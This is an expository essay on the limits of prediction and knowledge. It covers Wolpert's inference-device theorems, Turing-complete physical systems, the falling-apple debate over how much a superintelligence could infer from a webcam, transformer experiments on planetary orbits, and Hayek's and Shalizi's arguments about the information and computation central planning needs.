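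The proof does not depend on the order of events either. If t′ comes before t, it shows that no general-purpose observing or recording device can be infallible. Nor does it involve chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert points out that the results would hold in a finite, classical universe without any chaos. They would also hold for agents that could send signals faster than light, or compute things that no Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.)

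### How much the theorem rules out

A natural objection is that the question is contrived, since it is built from the device's own answer. Another device can answer it easily. An engineer who sees "yes" on the display knows that the universe is in G, and therefore that the correct answer was "no". The computer's operator can work this out too. If Wolpert counts the operator as part of the device, the operator's own conclusion at time t must be wrong, but she can still recognise the mistake a moment later.

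The theorem is therefore about answering questions, which is not quite the same as having information. On the possible-worlds definition, an agent can know something without being able to say so. Wolpert thinks this definition is too broad, because a rock on the Moon would count as knowing whether it is in sunlight just because its temperature depends on the sunlight. He requires a knower to be able to answer questions. Laplace's demon has to know the future but not announce it, so Wolpert is right to claim only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

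Wolpert also grants that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, and proves that for any given question, some device can answer it. But the device in his proof always answers "no" to the questions it is meant to settle, and its setup forces the universe into a history where "no" is correct. A servant could do the same with the lamp by switching it off when someone asks whether it is on, switching it on when someone asks whether it is off, and saying no each time. He would never be wrong, but nobody would learn from him whether the lamp was on before they asked.

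The definition of an inference device is so loose that the servant counts as one, provided he also says yes on some other occasion. This looseness strengthens the impossibility theorem, since even devices like the servant must fail on some question. But it makes the positive theorem weak evidence that useful knowledge is available. The camera is better evidence, since it infers the state of the lamp without changing it.

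### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices is harder to dismiss as contrived, because it concerns the ordinary question of what the other device will answer. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Theorem 1 is that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other.

His example is a rectangular grid in which every square holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with its spin up or down. A history of this universe is the choice of one square. The purple device's setup is the row of that square, and its conclusion is the spin of the purple particle there. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow particle's spin. Any row can be combined with any column, so the devices are distinguishable.

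Suppose that the two spins match in every square of one row and differ in every square of another. The purple device can then infer the yellow one. One chooses the row of matching spins to find out whether the yellow spin is up, or the row of differing spins to find out whether it is down, and then reads the purple spin. For the yellow device to infer the purple one as well, the spins would have to differ in every square of some column. That is impossible because every column crosses the row of matching spins.

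The general proof is by contradiction. If two distinguishable devices inferred each other, one would have a setup guaranteeing that their answers agree, and the other would have a setup guaranteeing that their answers disagree. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where the answers would have to both agree and disagree.

Three devices can infer one another in a circle if their setups are linked. Suppose each device has one setting that makes its answer agree with the next device's and one that makes it disagree. The number of disagreements around the circle has to be even. If physical links ensure this, any two devices can be in either setting, but their settings determine the third's. Wolpert proves that no such circle can exist if all the devices' settings can vary independently.

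The theorem applies to perfect inference, but Wolpert also has a result for fallible devices. He considers two devices with two settings each, where the settings are independent and equally likely. If 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, the product of their accuracies in inferring each other is at most 1/4. For instance, each might always be right about whether the other's answer is "yes" but do no better than chance about whether it is "no". For these devices, his formulas also imply that the two accuracies add up to at most 1, so if one device is perfect, the other can only guess.

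A stronger kind of inference resembles one computer running another's programs. A device strongly infers another if, for each of the other's setups, it can force that setup and guarantee a correct conclusion about the other's answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. If they could, the first would have a setup guaranteeing that their answers differ, and the second could force the first into that setup while guaranteeing that their answers agree.

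Wolpert calls a device universal if it strongly infers every other device in a universe and weakly infers every fact on a given list. His result is that a universe can contain at most one universal device, and he jokingly suggests calling this the "monotheism theorem". He summarises it as a limit of one strong inference device, but strictly, more than one is possible, because one device may strongly infer a second, which strongly infers a third. The same computer an hour later counts as a different device, so no computer could be universal for more than a moment, and even that would require infinitely many possible setups.

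### The box that does the opposite

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since the 1960s. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such a counterpredictive device would be easy to build. But suppose a predictor that knows the complete state of a deterministic universe has to give its prediction to the box. It seems the predictor must be right and the box must prove it wrong.

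A correct prediction must match the colour the box flashes, but the box is wired to flash a different colour from the one predicted, so no prediction given to the box can be correct. The predictor might still know what will happen, for example that it will say "red" and the box will then flash green. It could write "green" in a private notebook and be right.

Ismael traces the puzzle to a 1965 paper in which Michael Scriven used it to argue that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. In one of Scriven's versions, nobody reveals the prediction. The person being predicted has the same information as the predictor, works out what the predictor will conclude, and does the opposite. This led to a debate about which of them could calculate faster. Speed is irrelevant to Ismael's box, which waits for the prediction before it acts. The box also shows that the puzzle is not specific to human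 beings.

An observer outside the universe could predict both the prediction and the flash. A predictor inside the universe runs into trouble only because its prediction is a physical event there, so the box can respond to it. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers with emphasising this difference.

Ismael also describes a version without a box, in which someone asks an oracle whether it is about to answer "no". This is Wolpert's unanswerable question. If the questioner instead asks whether it is about to answer "yes", the oracle cannot be wrong.

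Philosophers disagree about what the puzzle shows. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the universe could know its total state. To work out everything that will happen here in the next second, one would need to know the state of everything that was within 61 light-seconds a minute ago. But light from that moment has so far arrived only from within 60 light-seconds. The outermost shell is always missing, however far back one starts. Even in a Newtonian universe with no limit on the speed of signals, one could not tell from a list of observed objects that nothing else exists.

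This is a good argument against complete knowledge of the world state, but it does not explain why the prediction fails. Dorst notes that a box can be built to tolerate small errors, so that it flashes green whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with slightly imprecise data could still work out what the box would do. The missing shell doesn't seem to prevent this either. Unless something catastrophic arrives from space, the box will behave as it was wired to, and any prediction fed into it will be wrong.

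Dorst instead draws a conclusion about the laws of nature, and defends a view that Ismael held earlier. On this view, laws are summaries of everything that ever happens, including the future, so a predictor cannot know all the laws before the box has flashed. A puzzle about a box with two lights is limited support for such a broad claim, and Dorst concedes that there may be no explanation beyond the logical impossibility. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the puzzle shows deterministic universes to be unpredictable. The safest conclusion is that a predictor cannot give a correct prediction to something that reliably does the opposite of what it is told.

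Ismael points out that these effects hardly matter for predicting the tides but matter a great deal for elections and stock markets, where people react to published forecasts. Even there, a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose publishing a turnout forecast of p per cent leads to a turnout of 80 − p/2 per cent. A forecast of 60% produces a turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 50% produces 55%, but a forecast of about 53.3% comes true. Whenever turnout responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct. Ismael's box has no such solution because there is no colour halfway between red and green.

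### Fitting the world inside itself

A predictor inside the world also has to store its knowledge there. If a world consists of 100 coins and 50 of them serve as an agent's memory, the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and the memory has only 2⁵⁰. The memory therefore cannot have a different state for each state of the world.

The agent could still make each memory coin a copy of one of the other 50 coins. If all the copies are correct, the state of the memory determines the state of the whole world. But some states of the world contain an incorrect copy, and the agent cannot rule these out from its memory alone, so it has to assume that its records are accurate.

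Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true of classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, the result directly concerns knowledge of the present state. Another observer might be able to check the records, but the same limit would apply to any system that contained both observers.

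An explicit description of everything must also describe itself. Suppose a country 1,000 km wide contains a map of the country that is 1 km wide and shows every detail. The map must show itself as a map 1 m wide, which must contain another map 1 mm wide, and so on. The sixth map would be a trillionth of a metre wide, much smaller than an atom.

Leaving out detail avoids this. A warehouse's stock list can include the entry "one stock list" without reproducing its own text. The list is complete at that level of detail and still fits inside the warehouse.

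Compression can also help an agent if the world is regular enough. A single sentence can describe a million coins that alternate between heads and tails. But in any fixed code, fewer than one in a thousand arrangements of a given number of coins have a description more than ten bits shorter than a list of every coin.

A description can contain itself without an endless series of smaller copies. This instruction, for example, produces its own text: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". It works because the quoted words serve as both the instruction and the text to print. Programs that print their own source code use the same trick. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their existence follows from a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938: for any computable way of transforming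 programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. If the transformation turns each program into one that prints the original's code, some program prints its own code.

*The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's idea to design a set of tiles that fit together into large blocks, each of which behaves like a single tile from the same set. Individual tiles do not need to hold a full description of the set, because the computation inside a block can read the parts it needs from its own layout.

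These examples show that self-description is possible, but they describe a fixed design. Printing its own code does not give a program information about what else is in the computer's memory or what is happening outside the computer. A complete model of the world would have to track both as they changed.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by the AI researchers Demski and Garrabrant, argues that standard theories of rational agents don't cover this situation. Those theories treat an agent as separate from its environment and large enough to model all of it. A real agent is smaller than its environment and is made of the same kind of parts. It also has to reason about itself, and the environment may contain copies of it.

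AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that no program can compute AIXI itself. If the world contains another AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among those AIXI considers. Extra storage would not solve this, because AIXI would still consider only environments that a program could generate.

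### Exact data and no method for the answer

An observer outside the universe, with unlimited storage, avoids all these problems. But it may still have no method for answering some questions about the future, even if it knows the present state and the laws exactly.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. Dorst notes the resemblance to the counterpredictive box.

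The same problem arises for any physical system that can imitate any computer. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single moving particle can do this in principle. The digits of the particle's position can encode the computer's memory. The surroundings deflect the particle so that each step of its motion changes the digits as the computer would, and the particle enters a certain region if the computer stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such a particle would ever reach its region could solve the halting problem. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a ball bouncing without friction on a flat table can also imitate any computer if the walls have the right shape, so whether the ball will ever reach a given region can be undecidable.

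Moore also asked whether a flowing liquid could compute. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, proved that one can. Their fluid has no viscosity and its flow pattern never changes, and the path of a speck carried along by it can imitate any computation. No general method can determine where such specks will end up. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror*, constructed another flow for which it is undecidable whether the paths through certain points ever return to their starting points. Both flows are mathematical constructions, and the 2020 one fills a three-dimensional sphere with a specially chosen geometry, which is very different from water in a tank.

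These results depend on idealisations that matter a great deal in practice, including infinite time and infinite precision. If the data are exact and each step is computable, an observer can simulate a million bounces to find out whether the ball reaches the region in that time. Only whether it will ever reach the region is undecidable. On a table one metre wide, a position accurate to the width of an atom gives only about 33 binary digits in each direction, so a computation stored in a real ball's position would soon run out of memory.

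A result about materials depends on infinite size in the same way. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no general method can determine whether a material has a gap from the interactions between its particles. The proof constructs interactions for which the answer depends on whether a given computation stops. For some such materials, the axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap.

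The theorem is about a lattice of particles that grows without limit. One could in principle calculate the energies of any finite piece of material, though a large piece would take an impractical amount of computing. The interactions between the particles are also highly artificial. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) finds that the undecidable behaviour is unstable for chains of particles, which suggests that it depends on fine tuning.

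None of this prevents an observer from knowing the present state. But even an outside observer who knew that state and the laws would have no method for answering every question about the future with an ordinary computer. An observer with a device more powerful than a Turing machine might answer these questions, but if it were inside the universe, it would still be subject to Wolpert's theorem.

### No set of all truths

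Patrick Grim argues against omniscience without relying on physics or computation. He restates his argument in the introduction to Plantinga and Grim, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, saying that a set of all truths would need at least as many members as it has subsets, because there is a separate truth about each subset.

Cantor's theorem rules this out, with a proof much like Wolpert's. Suppose each member of T is matched with a subset of T, and no subset is left over. Let D be the set of all truths that do not belong to the subset matched with them. If some truth d were matched with D, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not belong to D, which is impossible. So no truth is matched with D, which contradicts the assumption that no subset is left over.

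Alvin Plantinga replied that knowing every truth does not require such a set. This reply seems decisive to Lembke (2012), who adds that Grim's argument is incoherent because it undermines itself. Anyone who concludes that no statement can be about all truths seems to have made such a statement. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that "truth" does not refer to a kind of thing that one can collect and count, so the lack of a set does not show that an omniscient being would fail to know something.

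Some philosophers of religion have proposed weaker definitions of omniscience, but these may face the same problem. Lampert and Waldrop's *Grim Variations* takes no position on whether Grim's arguments succeed, but it shows that similar arguments apply to alternatives to the classical definition.

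## The falling apple: how much a little data can reveal

Laplace's demon starts with complete data, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the laws of physics from very little. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars around the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second. Each change carries one bit, and the message stops after 4,194,304 bits, which takes about seven weeks. Scientists come to think it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By the fifth picture, the scientists' equations predict almost exactly what they will see.

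Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. In the story's best-known passage, he writes that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. (General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.) He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

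Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. Some readers have misremembered this as a claim that the agent would know the laws of physics.

### Counting the evidence

The argument rests on comparing the size of a theory with the amount of data. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half the remaining probability. A theory that takes n bits to write down therefore needs roughly n bits of evidence before it becomes likely.

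One reader guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. Much of this is redundant because neighbouring pixels are similar, but even a hundredth of it would be enough bits to specify the theory.

People have managed something similar on a small scale. In 2022, readers of the forum LessWrong competed to explain an unlabelled binary file. They had two weeks and, according to the *alien message contest solution*, needed two days. A short program had generated the file by repeatedly applying a fixed rule to a list of numbers. However, that rule shaped the whole file, and the readers knew that someone had designed the puzzle to be solvable.

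A picture of an apple may contain millions of bits but no information about a particular question. Under Bayes's rule, the odds between two theories are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. If both predict the same pixels, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many frames the agent sees. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The claim about the apple therefore depends on how much the laws of gravity affect the picture.

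### What a webcam can resolve

A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through this question in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Even one video frame of the apple rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the next frame, marks near the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. This suggests that the patch is a solid, three-dimensional object.

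The third frame reveals acceleration. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple covers 1.1 cm more in each interval than in the one before, which is 11 pixels if each pixel covers a millimetre. The agent can measure this in pixels per frame squared, but it cannot convert the figure into metres and seconds without knowing the scale and the frame rate. It also cannot tell that the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly. A fourth frame would test this, but later frames add less and less, and titotal asks what frame 21 reveals that the first 20 did not.

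Newton's law of gravitation goes well beyond constant acceleration. It holds that all masses attract one another, with a force proportional to both masses and to one over the square of the distance. To see whether a webcam could detect this, titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it leaves out this division, but the conclusion is the same.) In the 0.32 seconds an apple takes to fall half a metre, the attraction moves it sideways by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² metres, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on the apple several billion times harder than this attraction does.

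The other effects that distinguish the theories are also far too small to see:

| Effect on an apple falling half a metre | Size | Pixels, at 1 mm each |
|---|---|---|
| The fall itself | 0.5 m | 500 |
| Earth's gravity growing stronger nearer the ground | 13 nanometres | 0.00001 |
| Difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's | about 0.35 nanometres | 0.0000004 |
| Attraction of a second apple | 0.0014 nanometres | 0.000000001 |

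The relativistic difference amounts to a slight change in the strength of gravity. The agent has to estimate that strength from the same frames, so it could not notice the change even with a much better camera.

Averaging over many videos would help only up to a point. If each video located an apple to within a tenth of a pixel, detecting the pull of the other apple would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ videos. Averaging also removes only random errors, and titotal points out that two apples side by side may alter the airflow in a way that always draws them slightly together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798, he needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with heavy weights, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

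### Many laws for the same picture

Philosophers say that data underdetermine a theory when other theories fit the data equally well. The apple might accelerate because the ground pulls equally on everything, because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship, or because objects speed up unless something stops them. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the agent has to suppose there is an object, out of view, about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. It also has to explain why two apples falling side by side show no sign of attracting each other.

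Some readers thought titotal made Newton's theory look too far-fetched. Anyone who thinks of attraction between masses might imagine large bodies outside the frame. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading evenly outwards covers a sphere whose surface grows with the square of its radius. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering, but saw no evidence in three frames that gravity varies with distance.

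titotal's essay includes a picture of an apple and one of grass, both computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's laws. One reader replied that somebody must have made them, so an agent could ask which kinds of universe contain beings who make pictures of apples. This might narrow the possibilities, but it relies more on the agent's assumptions about other universes than on the apple's motion.

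The accelerating spaceship is a more interesting rival explanation because Einstein started from much the same idea. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts how he imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that, from the inside, acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable. This ambiguity would stop an agent from confirming Newton's law, but if the agent saw different objects fall in exactly the same way, it might look for a theory like Einstein's, which explains gravity as geometry.

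### Proposing a theory and confirming it

titotal argues against the view that the agent would give Newton's theory a high probability and general relativity a fairly high one. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal rejects the weaker reading on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the agent could use its knowledge.

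Readers replied that a superintelligence could consider far more hypotheses at once than the three or four a person can. It might consider a theory at odds of one in a million, which is still very different from typing at random. Raising that theory to 99% would take another 27 bits of evidence, all from observations on which it and its rivals disagree. The falling apple provides no such evidence against Newton's theory. Yudkowsky's claim can therefore be consistent with titotal's calculation only if it is about which theories the agent would think of.

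Whether it would think of general relativity so early depends on how simple the theory is. One reader argued that it might be about as simple as Newton's for an agent fluent in the mathematics of curved spaces. titotal replied that a simulation of a falling apple would need less code with a constant downward acceleration. The reader objected that this confuses a simple law with one that is easy to compute. But hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are programs, so code length does count, though running time does not. titotal's better reply was that general relativity was a natural next step for Einstein because he already knew the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, neither of which the webcam shows.

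Another difficulty is that the agent must explain the whole picture. Besides finding a law of gravity, it has to account for cameras, light and apples. A reader who sided with Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a megabyte, or about 8 million bits, which is more than a whole frame holds even before allowing for redundancy. The same reader thought a gigabyte of video might be enough. These are guesses, but the kilobyte for general relativity is probably a small part of what the agent has to learn.

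The history of general relativity offers some support to both sides. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the theory as an example of a discovery that nobody could have made by finding patterns in data, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data. Astronomers had blamed a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit on a hidden planet. Zahavy concludes that language models cannot invent such theories, which is a lot to infer from one historical case. But the example does show that a mind can propose the right theory long before the evidence requires it.

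Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains that Einstein's theory accounted for a previously unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, with nothing adjusted to fit. The theory also predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. A theory of physics needs such observations because it can be consistent and still describe some other universe, whereas a mathematical proof settles the question without them.

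### Learning the laws and learning the state

Even an agent that guessed every law of physics from the apple would know very little about the state of the world. Suppose a coin lies in a closed drawer in the next room. The laws allow either heads or tails, and the webcam records the same frames in both cases, so after a million frames the agent would still have only even odds of guessing which side is up.

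The two faces of the coin differ slightly in shape, so turning it over would change its gravitational pull on the apple by a tiny amount. Yudkowsky notes that even the smallest correlation carries information. But the webcam rounds each colour to one of 256 levels, and the coin's effect is far smaller than that of a second apple, whose pull would shift the image by only a billionth of a pixel.

An agent can often learn about things outside the picture if they leave a trace in it. The apple's shadow shows where the light comes from. Astronomers detect planets around other stars by the slight, regular dimming of those stars, and work out what the stars are made of from their light. But one reader noted that nobody knows where the islands are on those planets. titotal added that these inferences rely on laws that people established through long experimentation on Earth.

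Describing the state of the world also takes far more information than describing its laws. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording each molecule's position and velocity takes about 5 × 10²⁴ bits at 33 bits per coordinate, which is enough to specify a position along a one-metre line to the width of an atom. A webcam sending 30 frames per second would need about 700 million years to transmit that much data. By then the record would be useless for prediction, because countless collisions would have magnified every small error in it.

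### A network trained on planetary orbits

The apple is a thought experiment, but researchers have tested whether AI models infer a law of gravity from data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict where each planet would go next. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. (R² measures the accuracy of predictions, and 1 is perfect.)

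To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of test data, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the program instead searched for a formula to match the predictions of a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses, it found Newton's law every time.

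The network failed despite having enough data to work out the force. It could not have done so from the orbit alone, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But Vafa and colleagues also included two true force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to infer. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions from each of five systems along with ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models' predictions for the remaining values were mostly poor. This was a small test of 2025 models. Their training data certainly covered Newton's law, but they failed to recognise where it applied.

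A later experiment, reported by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) in *From Kepler to Newton*, had a different outcome. They noticed that the earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct its own errors. When it received the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the planet's ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. When it received only the last two, the researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999.

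This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but Liu and colleagues supplied part of the answer. They chose two positions because they knew that, in Newton's mechanics, position and velocity determine what happens next. Two positions and an accurate prediction of the third also come close to giving the acceleration, just as three frames do for the apple, so finding the force inside such a network is not very surprising. They acknowledge that they had to know what to look for, and that the network does not produce an explicit law. They also did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of how the network handles new tasks.

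The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces. Ellipses and forces both correctly describe a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy on such orbits which description it has learned. The two would predict different orbits if, for example, another star passed close by.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test in February 2026. Researchers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Early attempts at such tests have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. When told about the photoelectric effect, one model trained only on texts from before 1900 suggested that light breaks up into many independent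 pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model took it no further. Another model, supposedly limited to texts from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of its sources were misdated.

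## The central planner: knowledge spread among people

A person may know what a webcam cannot show, such as which side of a coin is up in a drawer they closed. Much of the state of an economy is like this. Almost every fact is known to somebody, but nobody knows them all, so the whole is at best distributed knowledge, which people would have only if they pooled everything they knew. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this to argue against central planning, the direction of a whole economy by one authority according to a single plan. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) grants that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but objects that no mind ever has it.

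### Circumstances of time and place

Hayek accepts that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he is concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Knowing that a machine is standing idle can be as useful to society as knowing a better technique, but only if someone learns of it in time.

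He also argues that statistics cannot include such knowledge, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location and quality. A planner who knows only that there are 500 lathes cannot tell which one is free on Tuesday. This argument was strong when planners worked with totals on paper, but it is weaker now that a database can list every lathe separately and update its timetable by the minute.

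Databases help less with tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. (Hayek's essay doesn't use the term, though it fits part of his argument.) A machinist may hear that a lathe is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. A machine could perhaps learn this skill from enough recordings of failing lathes, but somebody would first have to realise that the sound mattered.

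Some of what a planner needs is not yet known to anyone. Suppose the planner asks the manager of a cannery how much tin it would use if tin became twice as scarce. The manager may have no idea, because nobody there has had a reason to look for a substitute. The present state of the cannery and its staff may determine the answer, but the planner could ask everyone who works there and still not learn it.

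### What a price leaves out

People who know only their own surroundings still need some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argues that prices give it to them in condensed form. In his example, a new use for tin arises somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, and its users need to know only that they should use less of it.

Suppose a mine floods and the price of tin rises from $30 to $40 a kilogram. A cannery switches to another material because $35 worth of it can replace each kilogram of tin. An electronics firm keeps buying tin because it would lose $200 for each kilogram it went without. The remaining tin goes to the firm that needs it more, although neither firm has heard about the mine or described its own production to anyone. The cannery's purchases then raise the price of the substitute, which affects firms that have never used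 tin.

The cannery can't tell from the price why tin is scarce. A mine may have closed, or a new industry may have started buying tin. Hayek thinks it very significant that the cause makes no difference to what the cannery should do. Prices therefore let people act sensibly without knowing the state of the economy, but they don't give anyone that knowledge.

Sometimes the cause of a shortage does matter. A cannery considering a new production line needs to know whether the shortage will last a month or a decade, and today's price may be the same in both cases. In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that prices are all a decision-maker needs to know only under conditions so extreme as to be absurd. He adds that prices reflect people's needs only to the extent that those people have money. A hungry person with no money, for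 example, does nothing to raise the price of bread.

### Computing the plan

Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins had also argued that a planned economy would involve too many equations for anyone to solve in practice. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. In 1967 he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that tended to overshoot. He still saw a use for the market in problems too large for any computer, and he expected actual sales to confirm or correct the computer's forecasts.

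Lange's two proposals require planners to know different things. For trial and error, they only have to notice shortages and surpluses. To write down the equations, they have to know in advance how much people would buy and firms would produce at any set of prices. Lange's computer helps solve the equations, but even a faster one would not supply those figures or make people report them honestly when the plan will affect their own lives.

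Shalizi examines how hard the computing is. He uses linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to create. It finds the plan with the greatest total value, given a fixed value for each product and fixed limits on resources. For n variables, m constraints and a tolerated error of ε, the best guarantee is that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

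If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the computing time grows as n^3.5. A problem with a thousand times as many variables then takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products. In 2012, good software on a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different products, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow.

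| Locations in the plan | Variables | Time, if 12 million variables take one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second |
| 10 | 120 million | 53 minutes |
| 100 | 1.2 billion | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years |

Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because raising the tolerated error from one part in a million to one part in a thousand only halves the computing time. Shalizi also reports that, as far as anyone knew, computing the best prices for firms to act on was as hard as computing the plan itself.

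The thousand years is an estimate, not a proven minimum. The formula covers the hardest problems of a given size, but in a real economy most products require only a few of the others. Shalizi is right that the economy does not split into independent parts, since everything requires labour, but a method might still exploit the sparse connections between products. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of variables, which he considers the best anyone could hope for, a plan for 1,000 locations would take 17 minutes. Even with the slower method, a computer a thousand times faster would finish within a year. Today's large computing clusters have far more than a thousand times the computing power of a 2012 desktop, although this kind of problem does not divide neatly among many processors.

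Economies of scale are a more serious difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries, and a planner cannot schedule half a flight. Linear programming assumes that every activity can shrink or grow smoothly, and no general method can solve large problems efficiently without an assumption like this. Shalizi notes that economies of scale also undermine the standard proofs that markets reach the best outcome. A planner could therefore fall well short of the best plan and still do as well as a market.

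### Collecting the data

Kantorovich's method needs accurate figures for every resource and production process. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on Soviet planning, quotes a researcher who complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Shalizi accepts that modern methods can cope with random errors if they average out. He is less hopeful about totals that lump different things together, because these distort the plan.

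A planner also has to know how much people value each product compared with every other, for example how many towels are worth as much as one lab coat. Nobody has an opinion about billions of such comparisons. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which also involves value judgements. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions of products in advance, so that the planner only had to produce as much as possible in those proportions, but someone still had to choose them.

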